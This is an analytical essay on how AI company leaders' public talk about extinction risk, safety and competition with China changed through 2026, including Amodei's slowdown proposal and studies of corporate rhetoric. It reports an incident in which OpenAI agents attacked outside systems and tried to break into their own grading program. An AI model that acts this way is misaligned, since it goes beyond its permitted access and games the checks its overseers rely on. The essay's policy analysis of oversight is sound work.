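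The speaker's goal probably mattered more than the audience. A company that asks for faster permits or relief from state laws weakens its case if it adds that its product might kill everyone. Whether leaders gave warnings also depended heavily on whether someone asked. In March 2025, Cruz asked Musk about the annihilation of humanity, and Musk put the odds at 10% to 20% within a decade. Two months later, Cruz chaired the hearing on winning the AI race, and neither he nor anyone else on the committee asked Altman the same question.

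Altman responded to the same 2015 sentence of his in 2023 and again in 2025, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the Senate in 2023, he talked about jobs, as Blumenthal had invited him to, and did not mention extinction even after Marcus objected. On Döpfner's podcast in 2025, he agreed with the sentence.

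## The call to slow down in September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but on September 12 he asked the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours. In the months between, AI systems did a growing share of the work of building their successors, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test, and more than a thousand people at the leading labs signed a letter about slowing down.

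### Testing plans and a call for binding rules

The White House took limited steps on AI oversight before the companies' leaders acted. On May 5, 2026, it announced voluntary agreements that gave the Commerce Department's testing center early access to several developers' models, according to the consulting firm EY. A draft executive order then proposed giving the government 90 days to review the most capable models. Trump called off the signing that month, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

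PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Sacks was among those who had objected to the draft. The order Trump signed in early June allowed only 30 days, and companies could choose whether to take part. Even so, it brought back part of the Biden order that Trump had revoked on his first day in office.

Amodei welcomed the order in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* but wanted binding rules. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here", and cited the hacking abilities of his company's Mythos model. He proposed regulating AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. His proposal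 resembles the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 and the prior approval he called disastrous in 2025.

Amodei thought that AI might soon look less like an airplane and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and would then threaten humanity as well as public safety. He argued that governments might need harsher measures only if that happened, and he did not yet ask for rules designed to prevent extinction.

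He still argued that democracies should share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, much as Anthropic had argued in its *2028* paper the month before. This was because a country with powerful AI, he wrote, could have the kind of advantage over a country three years behind that World War II Marines would have over medieval swordsmen. The technology site The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

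### The employees' letter and Coxon's resignation

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked Washington to support tools for slowing that progress if the world ever needed to, but it did not call for a slowdown yet or mention extinction.

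The letter was less of a staff revolt than readers might assume from the number of signatures, because senior leaders signed it too, including Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes a company statement from Anthropic endorsing the letter.

They wanted new tools because a company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind its rivals. Every lab might prefer a slower race, but unless it can check that its rivals have slowed down too, it does better by continuing, whatever they do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem and reported that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down.

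Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon went further than the letter. *Pacing consensus*, by the novelist Sloan (2026), quoted him on September 6 as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He had therefore made much of the same argument as Amodei before Amodei published his.

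Anthropic's staff used the starkest language. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned a few days before Amodei's essay and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Coxon also said that AI developers sincerely believe their technology "could kill us all" within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this above 10% within ten years. The blogger Trent (2026) reports both remarks in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*.

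Hubinger's number is easier to interpret than Amodei's 25% from the year before because it refers to extinction and has a deadline. It is still a personal estimate, and he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, but that explanation fits a chief executive's essay better than it fits Coxon, who gave up a job at the company and accused it along with the others.

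### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. He argued that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

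Amodei's second reason was the incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. A swarm of its agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic and other companies had experienced similar, milder incidents, so he wanted every developer to act as if this one had happened to it.

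Together these reasons explain why the rules he had proposed in June were not enough. Inspecting models before release would have been too late for OpenAI's agents, which caused trouble while the company was still testing them. It would also be too late for a model that is never released but is used inside the company to improve its successor. To deal with either case, someone has to monitor how companies train and use models internally.

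### The three steps

Amodei's plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
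2. **Coordination among democracies:** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Only the second step would slow AI development. It could also violate antitrust law, which can bar competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

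He also had to explain why he wanted a slowdown in 2026 but not in 2023. He argued that early models could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This argument is convincing for laboratory research, because nobody could have studied a swarm of agents in 2023. But he also argued that slowing down would give the public more time to decide how to use AI. That benefit did not depend on having better models to study. A slower pace after 2023 would have left more time to write laws, train evaluators and negotiate with China.

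### Keeping the American lead

The essay promised that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The commercial part of that promise is plausible if all the American companies slow down together, but the national lead would be harder to keep. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In May, however, Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months". If democracies may slow down only as far as their lead allows, a lead of several months is too short for a delay of a year or two.

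Export controls could make up the difference by widening the lead, or China could agree to slow down as well. In November Amodei restated the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so he hoped for both. Neither looked likely to produce much within the 6 to 12 months he had given for a dangerous swarm to appear.

In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked which abilities the lead was in, how large it had to be, and how an advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, anyone should assume the United States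 would still control it. The slowdown is Amodei's answer to that last question, but the earlier ones need answers too, because the size of the lead determines how much slowing he will accept.

### What the other leaders agreed to

Altman gave the most specific reply, which Manton Reece quotes in a blog post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same employee-like access. He did not mention governments or China. He explicitly committed only to the first of the three steps, and his agreement with the general aim leaves his position on the other two unclear.

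Musk wrote "Dario is right", reminded readers of his own earlier warnings, and repeated his belief that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). His language was the strongest any of the four used that day, but he did not promise to do anything at his own company.

Trent reports that Hassabis also agreed within hours but does not quote him, so it is unclear how much of the plan Hassabis meant to endorse. One signer of the July letter had already named Hassabis among the prominent leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

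Murphy's report that three chief executives were calling for "a global slowdown" went further than these replies. Altman's actions give his words some support, though. Gibson reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slower development, and that the company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Although a company can delay one product for many reasons, OpenAI gave up sales during the delay.

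### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the idea while visiting Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage and blaming "negative forces" for the fears behind it. On September 14 he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, the blogger Grech collected these remarks in *Dario Is Right* (2026) and noted that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had just endorsed.

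Some commentators sided with Trump, including Leavy (2026), who thought the president's instincts were correct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection that a slowdown would help China would be very strong against a halt, which Amodei also opposed, but it has less force against a plan that uses only part of an existing lead. Still, nobody can measure that lead exactly, and a country that overestimated it by a few months could fall behind by accident.

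Trump was also more willing to cooperate with China than his posts suggested. During a Chinese state visit that same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline is a small part of his third step, although it does not slow anyone down.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump brought company leaders to the White House to sign the voluntary accord. Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed for their companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his, on the day Altman was presenting new products at its developer conference. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

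- internal controls on a model's abilities and alignment, both in training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also commits companies to prevent their models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Such hacking is a form of loss of control, a risk that Howard Lutnick's 2025 task list for the testing center had omitted. Three of the signatories had reported incidents of their own before the accord.

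The third layer resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, though it does not require auditors to work in the company's offices or have an employee's access. Trump had accepted part of the checking that Amodei wanted but not the pacing, since none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates none. According to Basu, Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which made further action sound unnecessary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that JD Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

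Vance has also said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", which fits the suspicion of large companies he expressed in Paris. This is a fair description of Amodei but a less accurate one of Musk, whose three words did not ask the government for anything.

### Should companies set the pace?

Other critics wanted more regulation but objected to the people proposing it. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI postponed its own listing until it could, in Altman's words, "make confident safety decisions", but according to Basu, it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

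Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can fine a bank heavily. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He noted that Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. If the AI industry paid evaluators as well as its own staff, they would depend on the companies they were supposed to judge. He compared the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

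Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. Such a law could solve the first problem but would not automatically solve the second. Public funding would help, as would a rule against evaluators taking jobs at companies they had inspected, although that rule might make it hard to recruit good evaluators.

Karpf and Trent also suspect that the plan favors Anthropic. A common speed limit would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking, and Anthropic was ahead. But it would also stop Anthropic from extending its lead. A company certain of winning would have mixed feelings about such a rule, so self-interest alone does not explain the proposal very well.

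### The November outline

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, after Democrats won both houses of Congress. He outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks and accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement, and pace progress across the industry. It would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

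That wait is about as long as the review in Trump's abandoned draft from May, but the draft concerned models that companies were about to release to the public. Amodei wanted companies to delay using models in their own research, where he thought the dangerous acceleration was taking place.

Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge he had made against Anthropic a year earlier. Two parts of the plan weaken that charge. Amodei wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wrote that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would have asked for limits on state laws and a shield from those lawsuits. Rich companies could still afford testing and resident evaluators more easily, so whether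 the plan favors them depends largely on whether the law exempts smaller developers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported both provisions but thought that Amodei had to assume careful management could make AI safe, because Anthropic's whole strategy depended on that assumption. He argued that Anthropic's attempt to lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a leading company can also spread good practices, for example when recruits tell rival employers that they chose Anthropic for its safety work.

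### What the leaders took back

| Position in 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman: regulation should "not slow us down" | He agrees that the industry needs to pace the frontier, and promises access for evaluators |
| Altman: government approval before release would be "disastrous" | His September reply did not address this; Amodei wants the government to be able to block models |
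| Anthropic: federal rules are better than a patchwork of state laws | Amodei wants a federal minimum that most state laws may exceed |
| Amodei: democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states | Unchanged |
| Anthropic: the government should tighten export controls | Unchanged; Amodei supports three bills on the subject |

The clearest retreat is Altman's, in the first row, which took sixteen months. He no longer treated speed as something policy should always protect, though he had not said in public that his earlier view was wrong. A company's promise to admit evaluators is also much weaker than the licensing he called for in 2023.

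Amodei retracted less because he had made fewer statements of this kind in 2025. He did change his mind about state laws. In June 2025, he had been willing to let a federal standard supersede them.

All four still wanted to keep the United States ahead when they called for caution. OpenAI and Google had used the American lead in 2025 as a reason to avoid rules that might delay them. In 2026, Amodei used it to decide how much the country could slow down without falling behind. That allows him to warn about losing control of AI and about China in the same essay. If the lead disappeared, his argument for slowing down would depend almost entirely on an agreement with Beijing.

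## What studies of company texts show about the shift

Researchers have analyzed what AI companies say more systematically than selected quotations allow, by counting words on OpenAI's website, scoring executives' essays, sorting Senate testimony by theme, and rating how openly companies discuss extreme risks. These four studies give good reason to doubt that companies simply stopped talking about safety and started talking about China. However, none was designed to track a move from extinction warnings to competition, and all of them stop before September 2026.

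### Word counts from OpenAI's website

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, dated December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one term, and counted each term's uses by year. They mainly studied how OpenAI used the word "ethics", which appeared in only 16 articles, but they also counted words related to safety.

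| Term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to July | 2025 as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 | 552 |
| risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 | 341 |
| alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 | 31 |
| governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 | 9 |

The last column multiplies the 2025 count by 12/7, on the assumption that the articles cover seven full months. By that estimate, safety words fell by about 20% from 2024 to 2025 but stayed 44% above their 2023 level. If the collection ended at the start of July, the yearly rate would be 644 and the fall only 6%. Both estimates also depend on OpenAI publishing evenly through the year. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the collection ended, and a large release usually brings several posts about safety.

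The bigger problem is that these are totals, which rise when a company publishes more. Suppose OpenAI had published 50 articles in 2023 and 100 in 2024 (invented numbers). Safety words would then have fallen from 7.7 to 6.9 per article, even though the total rose by 79%. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), a study of how keyword lists mismeasure what speakers mean, provides a real example. It includes 8 interviews with the investor Ray Dalio from before February 2025 and 27 from the next 16 months, so the total for almost any word he often uses would rise sharply after that date.

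Comparing two terms from the same articles accounts for changes in how many articles a company published. For every 100 safety words, OpenAI used "governance" 8.6 times in 2023, 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.6 times in 2025, while "risk" rose from 53 to 62. The decline in "governance" fits Altman's retreat from licensing, but the 33 uses in 2023 could come from a handful of posts, and one post that year was about the governance of superintelligence.

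Some of the counted words also changed meaning. "Policy" peaked at 143 uses in 2017, when it mostly referred to the rule by which a program chooses its next action. By 2023 it often meant usage rules and proposals to governments. Early articles used "safety" for research problems, as in "concrete safety problem", whereas by 2025 the typical phrases were "safety check" and "safety testing". Each mention of the board's Safety and Security Committee also adds to the count for "safety", even though it is not a warning.

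OpenAI's labels for its news articles show the same trend as the word counts. It labeled 2 articles "Safety" in 2022, 13 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 11 by mid-2025, though it sometimes relabels old articles. In Altman's written Senate statements, by contrast, the number of safety words per thousand fell by more than 90% between 2023 and 2025.

### Scores for 14 executive texts

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded whole essays sentence by sentence to measure what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology to solve complex social problems. He chose seven people from a list of 19 executives and investors and coded two texts by each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published no op-ed, blog post or book chapter that met his criteria.

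Sentences that express this trust, brush aside a concern or offer a technical fix add to a text's pro score. Sentences that contradict the doctrine, admit a risk or propose a remedy other than technology add to its anti score. Each kind of sentence has a weight of 1 or 2, and he adjusts for length. He gives the example of an imaginary 2,000-word text:

1. Six sentences present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four put efficiency first (weight 1). Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.
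2. Dismissive or technical responses to concerns add 2, so the pro score is 10.
3. Contradictions of the doctrine score 1, and admitted risks and nontechnical remedies score 4, so the anti score is 5.
4. "Adherence" is the difference, 10 − 5 = 5. "Balance" is the smaller score divided by the sum of both, 5 / 15 = 0.33, on a scale from 0 (one-sided) to 0.5 (even).

If the same writer later replaced every admitted risk and nontechnical remedy with neutral sentences, adherence would rise to 9 and balance would fall to 0.09, even though the writer had added no praise for technology. A higher score can therefore mean more optimism or less caution. The score also measures competition talk poorly, because export controls and a licensing agency would presumably both count as nontechnical remedies. Altman's July 2024 op-ed about authoritarian rivals scored as only moderately pro-technology. *The Intelligence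 Age*, his essay on shared prosperity two months later, had one of the highest scores.

Five of the seven authors adhered more closely to the doctrine in their second text than in their first, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai was slightly critical of the doctrine in 2020 but strongly in favor of it in his Paris speech. The four most pro-technology texts and the two most critical ones all appeared after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, a pattern Pérez-Urbina interprets as polarization.

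This is weaker evidence of a change after ChatGPT than it sounds. Only Khosla and Pichai wrote one text before the launch and one after. Both of Taneja's came before it, and the other four authors wrote both of theirs after it. Since 10 of the 14 texts are from the later period, all six extremes would fall there about 7% of the time if the scores were random. Pérez-Urbina points out that four of the five texts that did most to marginalize concerns are from the later period, but three or four would be expected by chance.

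Two texts per author can show that these leaders differ widely and that one person can sound very different on two occasions, but they can't establish a trend, because the occasion changes along with the date. Amodei's first text, for example, was his remarks on Anthropic's safety policy at the Bletchley summit, and his second was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the benefits of AI. Pérez-Urbina gives a similar warning and says the scores are not objective measures of what anyone believes.

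Pérez-Urbina's reading of how writers handle risk is more useful. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that favored technology. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admitted no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers the habit insidious when the answer is always more technology. But people who think they have a remedy will usually mention it after the problem, so the pattern does not show that the writers were insincere. It does suggest that counting risk words will exaggerate how much warning a text contains.

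### Nationalism in the hearings of 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with Altman's. She sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found that industry witnesses kept raising three ideas, which senators took up: AI would bring tremendous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were promoting the country's values and interests by building it. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

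At the first hearing, in May 2023, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. He wanted to promote AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. At the third hearing, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Both remarks came before Altman's op-ed, Trump's election and DeepSeek's R1, so leaders who turned to this argument in 2024 were using one that had already been made in Congress.

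Leach did not count how often each idea came up or compare these hearings with later ones, so her study cannot show whether nationalism grew. Her nationalism category is also very broad. It includes Altman's request that new laws not stop innovation by small companies, open-source developers and researchers, although he did not mention any other country in that passage. Catastrophe is not one of her three ideas, even though Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at the second hearing. She probably left it out because she was interested in ideas that served the industry.

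### Ratings of how openly companies discuss extreme risks

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 3, 2026. One of the index's 37 indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders talk about possible catastrophes. The institute publishes the evidence for this indicator but does not grade it separately. Instead, it is one of ten indicators that count toward a grade for information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ in that category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

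These grades are a poor measure of how much a company's leaders warn about AI. Musk has talked about AI killing everyone more bluntly than almost any other executive, but his company still got a D. The grade also depends on whether a company publishes its models' instructions, reports incidents and answers the institute's survey, which xAI did not do this time. Another of the ten indicators is whether the company endorsed the institute's own October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so the grade depends partly on whether a company agrees with the organization that publishes it.

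The written summaries are more informative. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to November 8, 2025, so the two editions can be compared.

| Company | Evidence to November 2025 | Evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaders regularly warn of extreme risks | Warnings have sharpened, but the company's own commitments have weakened |
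| OpenAI | Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings" | The same judgment |
| Google | DeepMind's leaders discuss extreme risks regularly; Google's do not | The same judgment |
| Meta | Rarely discusses extreme risks | More emphasis on catastrophic risks since a change of leadership in 2025 |
| xAI | Musk warns; the company does not | The same judgment |

The Future of Life Institute's description of Altman's record as "tempered" is debatable, and "uneven" would be more accurate. The institute treats his 2023 request for licensing as a warning and his 2025 remark that government approval would be "disastrous" as optimism, but both are policy positions. Neither edition's entry mentions his warning to Mathias Döpfner in October 2025, though both entries quote a November post in which OpenAI said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems "as potentially catastrophic" and discussed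 whether the whole field should slow down.

A study of vocabulary alone would have recorded Anthropic's stronger warning about AI but missed that its commitments had weakened. In February 2026, a month after Amodei published his longest warning, the company replaced binding promises about its own conduct, including when it would consider a pause, with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

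### The vocabulary of competition

Wilfley and colleagues published yearly counts for nine main terms, none of them about China, competition or national security. Much of the evidence on how companies use the language of those subjects comes from their March 2025 submissions to the White House. Tech Brew (2025) found that OpenAI used the word "freedom" 22 times in 15 pages. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka combined close reading with computer analysis of submissions from companies, investors, universities and civil society groups.

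Such studies can show who used the language of competition and national security in early 2025, but not how much more they used it than before. Measuring the increase would require a similar set of documents from 2023, written for a government that had not recently announced a policy of AI dominance.

### Did safety talk shrink?

The evidence best fits the view that companies kept talking about safety but changed what they meant by it, while also talking more about competition. OpenAI's website used safety words far more in 2025 than in 2022, and probably more than in 2023, but increasingly to describe tests and procedures. Safety talk declined in some settings, such as Altman's Senate statements. Companies already talked about competition before 2024. Their lobbying and energy plans clearly show that this talk grew, but these studies do not measure by how much.

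This conclusion is best supported for OpenAI, the only company in the website count. It is least certain for extinction warnings, because "safety" covers topics from protecting children to controlling superintelligence. Extinction warnings could have become rarer even as total mentions of safety rose, and the published counts would not show it.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with a complete list of public texts by the main leaders and their companies from 2022 to 2026, including testimony and podcasts, and note the audience for each. IFP, a think tank, has already put some of this material in a searchable database, using AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions on the AI Action Plan.

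Coders would then label passages by where the danger comes from, whom it threatens and what remedy the speaker wants. Keyword searches cannot do this reliably, because even governments use "safety" in different senses. Two people should label each passage without seeing its date or author, and report how often they agree. They should also note whether the speaker or an interviewer raised the subject. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of rhetoric about AI in news coverage, separated motivational uses of a frame from critical ones and recorded who was speaking. Without the first distinction, coders would count a leader who condemns an arms race as promoting one.

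The results should include shares as well as totals. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, then estimated the share of research about safety over time. Titles are weak evidence, but a share does not rise merely because a company publishes more. However, the share of a speech about safety can fall even when the speaker says just as much about it, for example if a leader adds ten minutes about China and cuts nothing. The study should therefore also report how much each speaker said about safety.

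A study would also have to separate a change of message from a change of audience. Imagine a leader who mentions extinction in half of his podcast interviews and never in official statements. In one year he gives eight interviews and issues two statements, and in the next he gives two interviews and issues eight statements. The share of interviews and statements that mention extinction falls from 40% to 10%, although he has not changed what he tells either audience.

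The fairest comparison is therefore between statements the same leader made on similar occasions. If safety talk shrank, each leader would say less about safety. If companies redefined safety, they would discuss it about as much but shift from loss of control to testing and misuse. If leaders only added talk of competition, the safety passages would change little and those about China would get longer. Exact dates would show whether each change came before or after Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1.

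## Changed beliefs, political adaptation or commercial pressure

Even a complete count of company leaders' statements would not show why they made them. Observers usually explain the shift of 2024 and 2025 by changed beliefs, political adaptation or commercial pressure. The Senate hearings suggest a fourth possibility, that the leaders had feared both runaway AI and authoritarian rivals all along and spoke more about the rivals once lawmakers began asking about them.

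### What each explanation predicts

Leaders may have come to believe that extinction was less likely, that people could control advanced AI after all, or that a Chinese lead was the more urgent danger. If so, their language should have changed soon after new evidence appeared, and in every setting, including private ones. Leaders who interpreted the evidence differently should disagree regardless of what their companies sold, and leaders should resume their warnings if new evidence of danger appears.

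If a leader was adapting politically, his fears stayed the same but he told people in power what they wanted to hear. His language should change after elections, or in anticipation of them. It should change most in testimony and official submissions, and least on podcasts. Companies that face the same government should change their language in the same direction, especially those that need its help. The new language should last as long as that government is in power.

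If commercial pressure explains the change, leaders say what helps their companies raise money, win customers and avoid expensive rules. Their message would change when the company needs capital, faces a threatening bill or could win a contract. They would be most careful in what they say to investors, customers and regulators. Leaders of companies with different businesses would sound different, since a warning that frightens one company's customers may attract another's. Warnings would return once they helped the business, or at least did it little harm.

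If only the questions put to leaders changed, what they say should follow their hosts' agendas. Their earliest statements should include fears about both extinction and competition, and they should still give the same answer when asked about extinction. Companies' statements should differ only as much as their audiences do. What leaders write unprompted should hardly change until events lead people to ask about extinction again.

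These explanations can overlap. For example, a chief executive who praises a president hoping to get a data-center permit is adapting to politics for commercial reasons. The useful cases for telling the explanations apart are those in which they predict different things.

| Case | Changed beliefs | Political adaptation | Commercial pressure | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's op-ed, the SB 1047 letter and the first defense deals predate the Trump administration | Possible | Counts against | Fits | Counts against |
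| Warnings continued in interviews | Counts against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic and OpenAI diverged under the same government | Possible | Counts against | Fits in part | Counts against |
| Extinction language returned in 2026 under Trump | Fits | Counts against | Unclear | Fits in part |

### Testing the predictions

While Joe Biden was president, OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, Altman published his op-ed and Jason Kwon opposed SB 1047. Meta opened its models to defense agencies the day before the 2024 election. Anthropic announced its work with Palantir two days after the election, too soon to have negotiated the deal in response to the result. Companies may have been preparing for a Trump victory, but they were not yet responding to his administration.

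Altman's tone had softened even earlier. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes an interview he gave shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, in which he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Biden had just ordered developers to report their safety tests, so if Altman had wanted to please the administration, he would have sounded more worried.

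Political adaptation is easier to see after the election. In January 2025, the week he announced Stargate at the White House, Altman wrote that watching Trump more carefully "has really changed my perspective on him", as Nolan (2025) reported. He was changing how he talked about the president, but he had already been making the argument about authoritarian rivals for six months.

The interviews suggest that the change in message did not come simply from a loss of fear. In an October 2025 interview with Mathias Döpfner, Altman repeated his old warning about extinction, five months after a Senate hearing in which he did not mention it. He may still have changed his mind about something narrower, such as how much harm regulation does.

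Senators were asking different questions, which explains much of that contrast. It doesn't explain the op-ed, which wasn't a response to their questions, or Altman's reversal on licensing. Leach's study of the earlier hearings also suggests that the companies helped shape the lawmakers' agenda.

Under the same administration, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and refused the Pentagon's terms, while OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. Political adaptation alone cannot explain this difference. Commercial pressure explains it somewhat better, because Anthropic earns little from federal agencies. However, Anthropic also wanted faster permits and stood to lose a great deal if the government acted against it.

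The remedies these leaders propose match their business interests more closely than their fears do. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, according to Axios. Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended open models, which run on his company's chips. Amodei wanted mandatory tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the copying of models like his. Yet Hassabis, Altman and Amodei also supported measures that would put some burden on each of their companies. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that all three wanted outside testing before release and bodies that could limit access to dangerous models.

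#### What changed in 2026

The best evidence for changed beliefs is that the warnings returned. Axios reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training. A week after disclosing the incident, he told reporters in Washington that he supported legislation to slow AI. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) linked the change directly to the rogue agents.

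The government's position was less settled than Trump's posts suggested. According to Axios, officials admitted in private that they could not stay entirely hands-off, and they had already intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman could therefore have been adapting to a new mood in July. That explanation is weaker for September, because Trump attacked the slowdown within days of Amodei's call.

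Altman also had a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down, because OpenAI was behind. ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. Altman admitted to TIME that his company had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In the same interview he said, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." That was easier to say when OpenAI was already behind, but the company had also frozen some experiments and paused a major training run, which would make catching up harder.

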